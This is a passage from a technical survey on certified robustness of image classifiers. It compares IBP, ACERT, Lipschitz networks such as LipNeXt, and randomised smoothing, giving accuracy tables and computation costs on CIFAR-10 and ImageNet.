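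Nurlanov and colleagues report the average certified radius as a percentage of the cap, counting misclassified images as zero. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8.8/255, using IBP as the verifier, they found (all in per cent):

| Training | Standard accuracy | Average radius | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, certified loss only | 48.94 | 41.23 | 34.97 |
| IBP, 80% ordinary loss | 62.84 | 40.70 | 23.71 |
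| ACERT, certified loss only | 62.21 | 41.80 | 26.61 |

Compared with the first row, ACERT has 13 points more standard accuracy and a slightly larger average radius, but 8 points less certified accuracy at 8/255. The second row is the fairer comparison, because IBP can also reach about 62% standard accuracy if most of the weight goes to the ordinary loss. ACERT's advantage over that network is about one point in average radius and three in certified accuracy. Careful tuning of IBP may remove even that advantage, since Kaulen and colleagues' IBP network with 62.20% standard accuracy has 28.33% certified accuracy at 8/255, though their verifier was much stronger.

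The extra computation is modest, with a full run taking 7.2 hours instead of 6.1. One variant skips the search and uses the full radius for correctly classified examples and zero for the rest. It takes no extra time and raises standard accuracy from 48.94% to 54.35%. Much of the benefit apparently comes from no longer trying to certify examples that the network misclassifies.

When each example is certified at its own radius, readers lose a common standard. An average of 40% of the full radius could mean that 40% of the images are certified at the full radius and the rest have no certificate. It could also mean that every image is certified at 0.4 times the full radius, in which case certified accuracy at the full radius is zero. Certifying every correctly classified example at its own radius also means little. Any network with IBP bounds achieves this if the radii may be small enough, because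 the bounds approach the actual scores as ε shrinks. Publishing certified accuracy as a curve over all radii, as Nurlanov and colleagues do, solves the problem. The average radius is the area under that curve.

### Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant, computing a certificate takes only one forward pass, which Brau and colleagues describe as the lowest computing requirement currently known. The extra computation happens during training, when most methods recompute a norm constraint for every layer at every step. After training, the constrained weights can usually be stored, so prediction is as fast as for an ordinary network.

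*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces the computation needed for training by keeping each weight matrix orthogonal as it changes. Each update multiplies the matrix by an approximate rotation, made from the first few terms of a series, and a correction after every pass through the data removes the accumulated error. The network shifts parts of its hidden values by one position instead of using convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain. A network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier design with 86 million parameters.

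Their results on CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii (in per cent), show the same trade-off:

| Parameters | Extra training images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without extra data, the larger network has higher standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adding synthetic images from a generative model improved standard accuracy and certified accuracy at all three radii. On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. A separately trained network reached 41.0% standard accuracy and 22.4%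 certified accuracy at ε = 1.

The 73.2% in this table isn't comparable with MTL-IBP's 64.6% at 2/255, because the norms differ and neither ball contains the other. An ℓ2 perturbation of 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each.

With randomised smoothing at 100,000 samples per image, certifying the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes five billion forward passes, while a Lipschitz network needs 50,000. Choosing the number of samples separately for each input reduces the average, and *RRISE* (2026) lists reusing information from related classifiers as another way to reduce computation. Both methods still require noisy evaluations for each new input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) replaces the single noise level with an estimated one, which requires additional computation to train an estimator and fine-tune the classifier.

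*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the sampling step with a proxy that needs a single pass. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this reduces the computation for certification alone by a factor of 1,950. Including the passes needed for the prediction, the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51, or about 39-fold, with some loss of certified accuracy. The guarantee becomes marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, which is weaker than a guarantee for one chosen training example. Using full sampling when the proxy fails recovers all the original method's certificates, but the whole procedure is then only 2.41 times as fast as the original.

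Mao and colleagues make one comparison within a single norm, between their CIFAR-10 results in ℓ∞ and those of a recent smoothing method at six noise levels. At 2/255, the smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98%, with 65.47% standard accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41% and 78.82%. At 8/255, the corresponding figures were 14.57% and 39.86% for smoothing and 35.41% and 54.28% for MTL-IBP. More samples would not close a gap of that size, because smoothing's ℓ∞ radii are small for theoretical reasons, as *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) acknowledges.
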